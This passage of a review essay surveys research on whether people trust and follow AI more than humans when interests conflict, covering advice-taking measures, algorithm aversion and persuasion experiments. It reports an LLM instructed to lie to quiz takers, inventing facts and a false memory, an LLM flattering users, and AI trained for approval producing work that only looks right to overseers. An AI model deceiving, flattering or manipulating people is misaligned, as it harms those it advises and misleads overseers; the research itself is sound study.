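# Trust in AI and human conversation partners when interests conflict

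## What does it mean to trust a machine more than a person?

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that learn from text and can hold a conversation. People ask them for advice, negotiate with them, confide in them and check their output at work. Often the conversation benefits both sides, but sometimes the company or criminal behind the model profits when the person talking to it decides badly. Researchers have begun to ask whether people are more or less guarded in such conversations than they would be with a human in the same role.

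*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) reports an experiment on romance scams in which participants trusted an LLM posing as a human more than they trusted human operators, and more often did what it asked. The participants thought they were texting a person, so faith in computers can't explain the result.

### Trust and compliance

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a speaker is competent, honest and well-meaning, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. These three traits come from organisational psychology. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) traced trust to a person's perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, which can vary independently. A mentor can be brilliant and honest and still not care about you. Kern (2025), in *Conversing with chatbots*, describes how Fanny Lalot and Anna-Marie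 Bertram, psychologists at the University of Basel, applied the same three traits to chatbots. Trust in machines and trust in people can be compared because people can hold this attitude toward either. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability, and their "agent" may be a device or a person.

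Compliance, which the literature on automation mostly calls reliance, is doing what a speaker urges or giving the answer they urge. Trust pushes people towards compliance, but either can occur without the other. Lee and See give the example of operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Confidence in their own judgment can also keep people from relying on a system they trust. People also go along with speakers they don't trust when they have no alternative or nothing to lose. The review *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) calls this "reliance without trust".

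In the model of Mayer and colleagues, people act on their trust only if it exceeds the risk they see in the situation. The same modest trust can therefore lead someone to install a harmless app at a stranger's request but refuse to send that stranger a bank transfer. High compliance with a harmless request in an experiment may thus reveal very little about trust.

The gap between trust and behaviour also makes the research harder to interpret. *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (2023) concluded that one established trust questionnaire does not accurately predict whether people comply with an AI. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, warn that researchers who only use questionnaires may wrongly conclude that people will follow the system, while those who only observe behaviour may wrongly conclude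 that people trust it.

Some philosophers would object to using the word "trust" for machines. Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance on objects. A stool that collapses under you hasn't betrayed you, because you never supposed it had intentions. On this view, people can rely on an AI but can't trust it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) keeps the word for AI because people do attribute intent to it. That seems the better choice for conversation, since someone who says a chat partner seemed honest is reporting an attitude, whether the partner was a person or an AI. And when a business has set up the chatbot to mislead, the people responsible can betray the user.

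### Conversations in which interests conflict

An adversarial setting is a conversation in which one party, or whoever deployed it, gains from an outcome that leaves the other worse off. The machine itself doesn't have to want anything. If a retailer has tuned a chatbot to sell warranties that customers don't need, the setting is adversarial because the retailer's interests conflict with the customers'.

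The clearest case of conflicting interests is a conversation partner that deceives. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, define deception as manipulation that works by inducing false beliefs. They reserve "strategic deception" for a system that can produce the truth but produces falsehoods when its rewards or instructions favour them. This definition covers a chatbot instructed to talk people into wrong answers, but not ordinary LLM errors, which are accidental and benefit nobody.

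An adviser with a stake in a decision can mislead without lying. A mortgage chatbot that earns commission from one bank, for example, can mislead by leaving things out. People have long guarded against this in human advisers by asking who profits. Mayer and colleagues cite early research on persuasion in which speakers seemed less trustworthy when they had something to gain by lying. But people can only guard against a stake if they know or guess that it exists.

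A bargaining opponent is different because the conflict is open. Buyer and seller both know that a better price for one is worse for the other, so trust is limited to whether "this is my last offer" is true, or whether the other side will keep to the deal.

The person may also be an overseer, who checks, approves or grades the AI's work. Most of the time there may be no conflict between them. One arises when training has rewarded the AI for approval, because work that only looks right is then rewarded as much as work that is right, and the overseer bears the consequences when the two differ. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes monitoring as a search for signs of risk or faulty behaviour, and lists poor attention, motivation and training among the reasons overseers can miss them.

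How much doubt is sensible depends on the situation. A person facing a pure deceiver can safely disbelieve everything, but an overseer who rejects everything an AI produces gets no benefit from having it.

### The words and the label

If an experiment finds that people comply more with an AI than with a human, the AI may have said different things, perhaps at greater length or with more warmth. People may also have reacted to knowing what they were talking to, if they did know. The content effect is the difference made by what the machine says and how it says it, with the stated source held fixed. The label effect is the difference made by believing the source is a machine, with the words held fixed. A covert machine is an AI that people take for a human, and a disclosed machine is one they know to be an AI.

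Researchers separate the two effects with a two-by-two design. Either a human or an AI writes the messages, and participants are told that the writer is a human or an AI, regardless of which it actually is. In an invented example, four hundred people, a hundred in each group, chat with a partner who urges them to move their money into a worse savings account. The table shows the share of each group who do it.

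| | People think the partner is human | People think the partner is an AI |
|---|---|---|
| A human chose the words | 40% | 20% |
| An AI chose the words | 55% | 35% |

AI-written messages score 15 percentage points higher than human-written ones under either label, and the AI label lowers a message's score by 20 points whoever wrote it. A research team's result therefore depends on which conditions it compares. A team that compares an undisclosed AI with a human finds the AI ahead by 15 points, while a team that compares a disclosed AI with a human finds it behind by 5 (35% against 40%). A third team that changes only the label on human-written messages finds that the AI label lowers the score by 20. Their papers would seem to contradict each other, even though participants behaved the same way throughout. The disclosed comparison is the most misleading because its 5-point deficit hides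 a 15-point gain from the AI's words and a 20-point loss from the label.

Many studies give identical content different source labels, according to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024). This isolates the effect of the label, but *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the design can't estimate the effect of the actual source when that source never varies, usually because humans made every item. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) varied the label and the actual source independently, using 50 pieces of relationship advice by humans and 50 by an LLM. Their first experiment also had a group that saw no label, which helps show whether a gap between the human and AI labels arises because "AI" puts people off or because "human" reassures them.

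The full table also shows whether the effects add up, as they do in the invented numbers, though they don't have to. If the bottom right cell were 25%, the label would lower the figure for the AI's words by 30 points and the figure for the human's words by only 20. That could happen if, say, people discount warmth from a machine more heavily than they discount facts.

The effect of labeling a partner as an AI or a person is harder to isolate in live conversation. With a written message, researchers can change the label and keep the words the same. In a chat, someone who believes the partner is an AI may type curtly or test it, and the partner's replies will change in response. Part of the label's effect then comes from the changed words, so the two can't be cleanly separated.

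### How far advice moves people

When the answer is a number, compliance comes in degrees. The usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a first estimate to the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A buyer guesses that a used car is worth $8,000. An adviser says $10,000, and the buyer settles on $8,800. The weight of advice is the buyer's change divided by the gap between the advice and the first guess, which here is 800 / 2,000, or 0.4. A weight of zero means the buyer ignored the advice, and one means the buyer adopted it fully. A buyer who moves away from the advice scores below zero, and one who overshoots it scores above one. The measure also exaggerates small changes when the advice is close to the first guess. If the adviser had said $8,050, a final estimate of $8,100 would score 2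 and one of $7,950 would score −1. If the advice equals the first guess, the formula divides by zero.

A cautious listener who gives advice a weight well below one may still have no protection against an adviser with a stake in the decision. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser who wants the final decision to land on a target of its own and knows how much weight the listener will give its advice. The adviser exaggerates to make up for the low weight. To move the buyer with a weight of 0.4 from $8,000 to $10,000, it has to say $13,000, because the buyer moves only 0.4 of the $5,000 gap. The model assumes that the buyer averages mechanically and never wonders why the figure is so high. Real buyers sometimes do, and much depends on whether they question a machine's figure as readily as a person's.

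### Discernment

Neither trust nor weight of advice measures whether people follow the right advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that someone can accept everything a highly accurate system suggests and score well without judging any of it. Appropriate reliance, in their sense, requires telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Discernment, the part of this that experiments can measure, is how much more often people follow a speaker who is right than one who is wrong.

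Signal detection theory, a standard tool from the psychology of perception, gives a way to measure it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it as follows. Following a correct speaker is a hit, and following a wrong one is a false alarm. Imagine that each piece of advice gives the listener some impression of soundness, stronger on average when the advice is correct, and that the listener follows whatever exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the average impressions that correct and incorrect advice make, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, which assume that both kinds of impression have the same spread:

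d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −(z(hits) + z(false alarms)) / 2

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d' of zero means people follow wrong advice as often as right advice. A negative c means they accept advice readily, and a positive c means they are reluctant to. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% would make z infinite, so researchers adjust them slightly toward 50%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of trials, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11.

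More trust can show up in either number. A person who thinks a speaker is usually right may demand less evidence before going along while still reading each argument with care. That is a looser criterion. Or the person may stop checking, so that the clues that separate good advice from bad never register, and sensitivity falls. Someone can also do both. These invented figures compare a human speaker with three machines:

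| Speaker | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| Machine, looser criterion | 85% | 49% | 1.06 | −0.51 |
| Machine, lower sensitivity | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Machine, both | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |

If half of all the advice is right, people follow the human 50% of the time and the machines 67% (looser criterion), 50% (lower sensitivity) and 70% (both) of the time. A study that measured only total compliance would find almost no difference between the looser criterion and the combination, and would miss a loss of sensitivity alone. The remedies also differ, because a warning to be more suspicious may tighten a loose criterion but won't help someone who can't tell good advice from bad.

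In the model of Berger and colleagues, a loose criterion for accepting advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person. But in an adversarial setting, an opponent can encourage a person to adopt a loose criterion by being right about small things, then use that trust to mislead them on the one answer that matters.

Oversight research often reverses the signal and noise labels. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the AI's error as the signal, so a hit means reporting a real error. If every answer the overseer doesn't report counts as accepted, sensitivity (d') is the same under either convention, but the criterion (c) changes sign. The same tendency to trust the AI therefore appears as a lax criterion for accepting answers under one convention and a strict criterion for reporting errors under the other.

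Many adversarial experiments can't produce these numbers. If the speaker misleads on every question, participants never get a correct answer to follow, so the study yields only a false-alarm rate. A low rate could mean that participants saw through the lies, or that they would have rejected the truth just as often.

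## Do people follow advice more readily when it comes from a machine?

A machine that works against people may influence them partly through habits they formed with harmless machines, so it helps to know how people treat a machine's advice when nobody gains by misleading them. Psychologists began studying this long before LLMs, mostly using advice from statistical formulas that predict a number, and have reported two opposite effects. Algorithm aversion means giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm, and algorithm appreciation means giving it more weight for the same reason.

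### The judge-advisor experiment

Much of this work uses the judge-advisor system. A participant, the "judge", estimates some quantity, such as the weight of a stranger in a photograph. The researchers then show the judge an advisor's estimate, and the judge gives a final answer, often with a bonus for accuracy. The weight of advice measures how far the judge moves from the first answer towards the advisor's estimate. Researchers can isolate the effect of the label by changing only whether they attribute that estimate to a person or a machine.

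If the adviser is an ordinary person picked at random, the judge should usually move about halfway toward the adviser's estimate. Suppose they are guessing the weight of a stranger who weighs 164 pounds, and the judge says 150 and the adviser 180. Each is off by about 15 pounds, but their average is off by only one because one guess is too low and the other too high. When both guesses are too high or both too low, the average's error is midway between theirs.

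People usually move their own estimate only 30 to 35% of the way towards an adviser's, according to Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) in *Algorithm appreciation*. The review *Advice taking in medical decision making* describes this as egocentric discounting, the tendency to put more weight on one's own judgment than on advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets covering more than 17,000 people, who moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose description suggested low quality, 37% if the description was neutral and 48% if it suggested high quality. The word "algorithm" may work in the same way, by suggesting that the estimate is probably good.

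### Aversion after errors, appreciation before them

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in *Algorithm Aversion*, a study of how people choose between a human forecaster and a more accurate statistical one. Some participants first watched the algorithm make forecasts, including mistakes. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the human's. Those who had watched the algorithm were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake.

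Later papers often cited this as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general. Logg and colleagues object that participants who had seen no forecasts either preferred the algorithm or were indifferent. Their own experiments also study people who know nothing about the algorithm's record.

In their first experiment, 202 people estimated a stranger's weight from a photograph. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was the average of 415 earlier guesses and one pound off the truth. Averaging is a very simple algorithm, so the researchers could honestly attribute the number either to other people or to an algorithm. They repeated the comparison with other tasks:

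| What participants estimated | Weight of advice from people | Weight of advice from an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's weight | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Next chart positions of pop songs | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How one stranger would rate another as a date | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| A stranger's weight, with a single person as the human adviser | 0.35 | 0.50 |

In the first experiment, the algorithm's advice also raised people's stated confidence in their estimates by almost 9 points out of 100, compared with about 4.5 for those who thought the advice came from people.

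Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, recruited largely through a mailing list for the study of judgment and decision making, to predict the dating result. On average, the researchers expected participants to give human advice 14 percentage points more weight than the algorithm's, but participants had given human advice about 12 points less.

All of these effects come from how the advice was labelled, and each is a difference between two low figures. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one earlier participant and the algorithm's advice came from the guesses of 314. To be as accurate as possible, people should have moved halfway towards the person's advice and all the way to the algorithm's. They moved 24% and 34% of the way, respectively, so they underweighted the algorithm's advice more than the person's even though they gave it more weight.

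### Why experiments disagree

Whether people have seen an algorithm fail explains only part of the disagreement. Logg and colleagues describe earlier work by Dijkstra in which people agreed more with an argument about a logic problem if they thought it came from an "expert system", and still did after seeing the system err.

People's preference for an algorithm also depends on whose judgment is the alternative. Logg and colleagues borrowed a task from Dietvorst's team, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers, and let people choose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm's, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. The results of experiments that compare an algorithm with the participant's own judgment therefore reflect overconfidence as well as any feeling about machines.

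People are less likely to favour a machine's advice when the alternative is a human expert rather than a fellow participant. Logg and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Promberger and Baron in which people who imagined being patients followed a doctor's recommendation of an operation more often than a computer's. According to the review *Advice from artificial intelligence*, people also say they prefer human experts to AI for financial advice, and more strongly for healthcare. Some of this may be sensible, since a good doctor probably knows things that a stranger in an online study doesn't. But in *Robo-investment aversion*, participants picked the human's advice 57.3% of the time even after learning that humans and computers performed about equally at judging stocks.

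The result also depends on the expertise of the person receiving the advice. In the last of Logg's main experiments, 70 US national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and they did not favor algorithms as lay participants did. When both groups received algorithmic advice, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than those of the lay participants, who gave the advice more weight.

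Whether people prefer advice from AI also depends on the kind of decision. Jackson Lu, a professor at MIT, and seven co-authors statistically combined the results of many studies in a meta-analysis. MIT's *How we really judge AI* reports that they propose people favour AI when they think it more capable than humans and see no need for advice tailored to the individual. Otherwise, people favour humans. MIT Sloan gives the example of skin cancer, which AI can diagnose as well as people can. Patients are still reluctant to rely on it because they want attention to their own case.

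Lu and colleagues analysed 442 effects from 163 studies and expressed the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores (by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large). The gap was 0.27 in favour of AI where both conditions held and 0.50 against it elsewhere. The account fits most of Logg's tasks, but it doesn't easily explain the dating result, because guessing whom a particular woman will find attractive seems about as personal as a prediction gets. Perhaps people demand personal treatment only when the prediction is about them.

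*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), a second meta-analysis of similar size, found a more negative average response to AI. It pooled 440 effects from 76,142 people, with an overall d of 0.21 against AI. Aversion had almost vanished in the most recent years, especially in judgments of competence, and it was smaller in more realistic experiments. Older findings of aversion may therefore be a poor guide to people who now use chatbots every day. The two meta-analyses also disagree about robots, which drew the most negative responses in this one but relatively favourable ones in Lu's. Because the results depend so much on which studies are included and how researchers classify them, they are better for spotting broad patterns than for predicting a new case. The newest meta-analysis, *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (2026), covers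 1,191 effects, but they concern how customers see automated service agents, not whether people take advice.

Some of the older aversion may come from asking people to imagine decisions. Logg and Schlund (2024), in *A simple explanation reconciles "algorithm aversion" and "algorithm appreciation"*, attribute the split to whether the judgments were hypothetical or real, and the shrinking effects in realistic studies fit this explanation. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, found little aversion even in an imagined decision, once people had equal information about both sides. They asked 211 people whether an algorithm or a human expert should help invest a tenth of their income, and varied the promised return and who had the final say. On a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), the average was 3.75, not reliably different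 from the midpoint. Across their three experiments, people based their choices on the return and their own control over the decision.

High stakes seem to make people more likely to favour human advice. A meta-analysis summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* found that people rate AI and human advice about equally as bystanders but prefer human advice when they must decide whether to accept it. The preference weakens when the decision feels remote or has little to do with them. *When it really matters* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which people were less willing to use an algorithm for especially important decisions, even though it was recognisably better than a human expert. If that holds generally, people should be least inclined to favour machine advice in the conversations where a hostile adviser could do the most damage.

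### Choosing an adviser and following one

Many of these studies ask which adviser people would pick, while others measure how people use the advice they receive. The two measures can give different results. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, by Musso and Kappes, reports two investment games with real incentives, one with 138 people and one with 578. In each round, participants chose an investment, saw advice from an AI or a human, and chose again. In the first study, they slightly preferred the human adviser, averaging about 57 on a scale from 0 (strongly the AI) to 100 (strongly the human), but they moved equally far towards the advice from both, with an average weight of advice of 0.43. The second study found the same pattern.

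Musso (2024), in a conference abstract on the same experiments, concludes that people's preference for an adviser is independent of how much they use its advice. That slightly overstates the result, because people with strong preferences did use their preferred adviser's advice more. For everyone else, a mild preference for humans did not reduce the machine's influence.

In a set of experiments reported in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, Merkle (2025) gave 1,176 people investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional, again with real incentives. People followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them, but most chose the professional when they could pick their adviser. Merkle attributes this choice to people being unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations. Participants thought less highly of the AI when they saw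 how the investments performed along the way, which Merkle suggests is because the results distracted them from the quality of the advice.

Since the recommendations came from two different sources, their wording may have mattered as much as the label, or more. Stradi and Verdickt's *Man vs. Machine* (2024) focused on AI's involvement in a forecast and found the reverse in four incentivised experiments with 3,600 people in the United States. Participants imagined receiving stock market advice from human experts, AI or both together, according to the University of Auckland's *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?* (2024). They adjusted their expectations of stock returns after reading an analyst's forecast, but less so if the analyst had used AI, and they found such forecasts less credible. Women, Democrats and people who knew more about AI responded more strongly to the AI forecasts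 than others.

A label that lowers trust and wording that raises it would account for both findings. However, people don't always prefer AI wording. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), participants ranked three pieces of advice on the same financial problem, written in the styles of an AI, an expert and an online community. The expert style came first for 47.4% of them and the AI style for 23.5%. Among participants who saw no labels, the figures were 47.8% and 20.7%, so prejudice against AI can't be the reason. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) gives some idea why. Readers found the AI's advice harder to read than the expert's (d = 0.47), a worse fit for the person asking (d = 0.39) and more likely to mislead someone who knew little about money (d = 0.30). In both studies, people judged advice on somebody else's problem, whereas Merkle's participants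 had a stake in the outcome. The quality of the particular texts probably matters too, and one model's advice can't represent all AI advice.

### Advice in a conversation

An adviser has more room to disagree and respond to objections in a chat than in a single number or paragraph. *Whom Do We Trust?* (Amiot, Charoy and Dinet, 2023) reports the largest gap in favour of a machine. An assistant on a messaging app asked 48 people 20 multiple-choice questions about wilderness survival. Half thought the assistant was a chatbot called COCCO, and half thought it was a researcher called Hugo. No AI was involved in either case, and a member of the research team wrote or sent every message, following the same script.

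On up to half of the questions, the assistant contradicted the participant's answer, whatever it was, and offered a chance to change it. People changed their answers 63.7% of the time for COCCO, the chatbot, and 31% of the time for Hugo, the man. When the assistant gave no reason for disagreeing, people changed half of their answers for the chatbot and only 12.8% for the man. Giving a reason, in the form of a hint, narrowed the gap, with rates of 72.6% for the chatbot and 47% for the man.

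This nearly isolates the effect of the label, but COCCO replied in about two seconds and Hugo in about twelve, and Hugo's phrasing varied more and included small, uncorrected typing errors. Participants talking to Hugo also sent longer messages and justified their answers in 75 messages, compared with 4 for COCCO. Participants may have felt challenged to defend their answers when a person contradicted them, but taken a chatbot's "are you sure?" as a prompt to pick again.

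Amiot and colleagues also consider whether the chatbot group guessed that the study was about the chatbot and went along to be helpful. They reject this because the participants who followed COCCO most thought they had scored worse. That isn't a convincing reason, since someone who goes along to please the researchers may well expect to lose points. The exact size of the gap is also uncertain, with only 24 people in each group. But the experiment does show that people can follow advice without believing it. Suspicion was about as common in both groups, with nine comments from the chatbot group and seven from the human group mentioning feeling manipulated, yet the chatbot group complied twice as often.

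Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found that people trusted the machine much more than a human adviser but were no more likely to follow its advice. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize to give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, some discussed the choice in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, others did so with another participant, and the rest received no advice. The researchers truthfully told everyone who had a partner whether it was a human or an AI. The final sample was 572 people, about a quarter of whom served as the human advisers.

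Participants rated the LLM's trustworthiness at 5.64 and the human's at 4.35 (d = 0.92) on a seven-point scale covering competence, honesty and loyalty to the participant's interests. They also found the LLM more rational and its advice more convincing. Yet average donations were £25.8 after talking to the LLM, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Each average has a margin of about £4 either way, so the experiment could have missed an effect of a few pounds, but it would probably not have missed an effect on behaviour as large as the one on trust.

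The LLM wrote an average of 525 words per conversation and the human advisers 64.5, even though the human chats lasted about a minute longer. The LLM more often gave facts about the charity and reasons for its suggestions. It also endorsed the participant's plan, openly or by building on it, in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the humans, and this flattery may have won it some trust. The human advisers were strangers from an online panel, so the trust ratings compare an LLM with amateurs who said little.

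Neither adviser had a reason to push for a particular amount, which probably explains why trust in the LLM didn't make participants follow its advice more readily. Only a third of the human advisers named an amount to give, compared with 64% of the LLMs, and the amounts they named were almost the same, £35.9 and £36.7. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, outside a conversation, it gave away the full £97 in all 20 trials, but in conversation it adapted to the person it was advising. So participants received little advice that differed from what they already wanted to do or from what another human would have told them. The experiment didn't test what they would have done if the trusted LLM had insisted on giving £97 or giving nothing.

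Everyone who talked to the LLM believed it was an LLM, but only 64% of those advised by a human believed their partner was human, despite the researchers' assurance. Maier and colleagues repeated their main analyses with only the people who did believe it, and the differences in trust and the similarity of donations remained. This is reassuring, although the believers may have happened to get chattier or more natural partners. As LLMs spread, researchers will find it harder to convince participants that a human partner is human.

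In other experiments on moral and generous behaviour, machine advice had no consistent advantage over human advice. Maier and colleagues cite Leib and colleagues (2024), who found that advice encouraging dishonesty made people more dishonest whether it came from a human or an AI. They also cite Babin and Chauhan (2026), whose participants preferred human advice and behaved more generously after it. On personal matters, they cite Luettgau and colleagues (2025), who found that people readily follow AI advice but that it does not improve their well-being. This doesn't show that people follow AI more readily than humans, because they might follow a friend's advice just as readily.

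### What appreciation can explain

Algorithm appreciation can affect only people who think they are dealing with a machine. When people are told that their adviser is a machine, it plausibly explains part of why they follow the advice if the question has a factual answer, the human alternative is an amateur, and they haven't seen the machine fail. These conditions roughly hold for someone who asks a chatbot which plants are safe to eat. But people who could ask a doctor or a financial adviser about an important decision may well start out preferring the human.

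Appreciation also doesn't explain well why a machine persuades people when it has said more than a human adviser, or said it better. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot promoting the worse of two funds swayed people more than human advisers with an incentive to promote it. The label, the chatbot's arguments or both could produce such a result. The judge-advisor experiments can't show which, because their advisers make no arguments.

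Those experiments also don't establish that people give extra weight to a machine's bad advice. Most of the advice in Logg's studies was good, so listening to it made people more accurate. The study with the national security professionals included one bad forecast by chance. The advice gave a 12% probability that a country would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016, and one did so two days before the deadline. Across the three forecasts in that study, calling the adviser an algorithm made no difference to the accuracy of lay people and professionals taken together.

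Dietvorst and colleagues found that people quickly lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. This tendency could protect people from a machine that misleads them, but only if they can see its errors. The participants saw each forecast next to the correct result, but someone whom a chatbot has talked into a bad pension plan may not find out for twenty years.

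## Can an AI mislead people better than a paid human can?

Two experiments have compared an AI with paid humans at talking people into choices that cost them money. One used a quiz and the other a choice between two investment funds. Both chose at random whether a persuader argued for the better or the worse option, so the results show how much an AI can help the people it advises as well as how much it can harm them.

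### A quiz with an unreliable partner

For *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues recruited 1,242 people in the United States. Some became persuaders. The rest took a ten-question quiz, either alone or while chatting with one of the human persuaders or Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each question had two possible answers, and a random draw decided which one the chat partner had to argue for, so almost everyone who had a partner was pushed toward the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

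Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a human or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful". They spent two to three minutes on each question. Everyone earned £5, and the 50 most persuasive human persuaders and the most accurate quiz takers received £10 bonuses. About one human persuader in seven got a bonus, so the incentive to persuade was modest.

About a third of the questions were general knowledge. Another third paired a real answer with an invented one, such as whether the Incas or the nonexistent "Shiamesh" had no written language. The rest were forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. Persuaders saw the correct answers to the first two types of question. For forecasts, they saw how the figure being forecast had changed over the previous two weeks.

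Schoenegger and colleagues told Claude to treat the task as a game its partner had agreed to, to lie where necessary and never to admit which side it was on. When one quiz taker had to judge whether Darwin sailed on the Beagle, Claude wrote that the ship was really HMS Endeavour and claimed to remember this from a history of science class. A human persuader given the same task said the ship was the Terrier, named after the boat builder's favourite breed of dog.

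| | Partner was Claude | Partner was a paid human |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance on all questions | 67.5% | 59.9% |
| Compliance when the partner pushed the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Compliance when the partner pushed the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Accuracy when the partner pushed the right answer | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| Accuracy when the partner pushed the wrong answer | 55.1% | 62.4% |

Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans whether it argued for the right or the wrong answer, and its lead was larger for wrong answers. The compliance figures overstate the influence of both, because they include people who would have picked the wrong answer anyway. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points lower when a human misled quiz takers and 15.1 points lower when Claude did, about twice the drop.

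Two figures in the table look inconsistent. When Claude pushed the right answer, 88.6% of answers followed it, but only 82.4% were right. Most of this 6.2-point gap probably comes from how Schoenegger and colleagues scored the forecasting questions. They scored compliance by whether people went along with the past trend, but accuracy by what happened two weeks later. The trend held for 14 of the 18 forecasting questions. On the other four, anyone who followed an honest persuader was wrong. Those four questions supplied about 7% of all answers, so the difference in scoring could create a gap of up to 7 points.

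Without the forecasts, Claude's lead was slightly larger. Quiz takers followed it to the wrong answer 40.0% of the time, compared with 28.2% for humans, and to the right answer 94.0% of the time, compared with 89.8%. But the lead towards right answers was no longer statistically significant when Schoenegger and colleagues dropped the 12 questions that more than 90% of people answered correctly on their own. The lead towards wrong answers held in this and every other check they ran.

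Both kinds of partner argued for right and wrong answers, so the quiz also allows a rough estimate of how well people told right advice from wrong. With the forecasts left out, the average rates give nearly the same sensitivity (d') for people advised by Claude (1.81) and people advised by humans (1.84). The criterion (c) was −0.65 for Claude and −0.35 for humans, which means people went along with Claude more readily. Some of the sensitivity comes from what people already knew about the questions, so it doesn't show how well they read their partner.

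### What quiz takers thought they were talking to

Claude's lead probably came more from what it wrote than from people's trust in AI. Nobody told the quiz takers whether their partner was a human or an AI, but 91% of those paired with Claude and 51% of those paired with a human guessed that it was an AI. Among those with a human partner, Schoenegger and colleagues found no significant difference in compliance between the 161 who thought their partner was an AI and the 157 who didn't. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that randomly labeled partners as human or AI, because partners who seemed like AIs may also have written differently. But if believing their partner was an AI made people much more compliant, the comparison should have shown some sign of it.

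Claude also wrote about five times as many words per question as the humans, and its lead shrank as the quiz went on.

### The follow-up with DeepSeek

A second model, DeepSeek v3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did less well. Schoenegger and colleagues ran the quiz again with 559 new participants, 374 with DeepSeek v3 as their partner and 185 with no partner. They recruited no new human persuaders, so they compared DeepSeek v3 with those from the first experiment, using only the two types of question that appeared in both experiments.

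Overall compliance was 62.6% with DeepSeek and 59.3% with humans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Compliance was also similar when they pushed the right answer, at 91.9% and 89.8%. DeepSeek was significantly more persuasive only when pushing wrong answers, with 34.7% compliance against 28.2% for humans. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on Claude because the two groups took part at different times and participants weren't randomly assigned to them.

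Both models had a bigger lead over human persuaders when they were lying. People already knew most of the answers, so a persuader arguing for the right answer could improve their accuracy only a little, while one arguing for a wrong answer could lower it a lot. The bigger lead may therefore come from the easy questions rather than from a special talent for deception in LLMs. Schoenegger and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest using harder questions.

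### Two funds, one of which is always worse

The quiz takers had no particular reason to suspect their partner of profiting from their mistakes, but Greubel and colleagues built their experiment around that suspicion. They ran it online in April and May 2026 with a final sample of 3,700 people, of whom 2,300 played investors. The others played advisers or represented a bank that could gain from the investor's choice.

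Each investor received 100 units of play money in each of six periods, and units were worth 25p per 100 at the end. The investor first decided how much to put into an index fund every period, with the rest going into a savings account that paid no interest. The investor then made the key choice, between two funds that tracked the same imaginary stock index and differed only in their fees. Fund A charged 2 units for each purchase and took 9% of the final value. Fund B charged 6 units for each purchase and took 3% of the final value.

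This looks like a gamble on how well the market will do, but it isn't. Money that goes into either fund grows by the same factor, because both follow the same index. For an investor who puts in x units per period, the final value is

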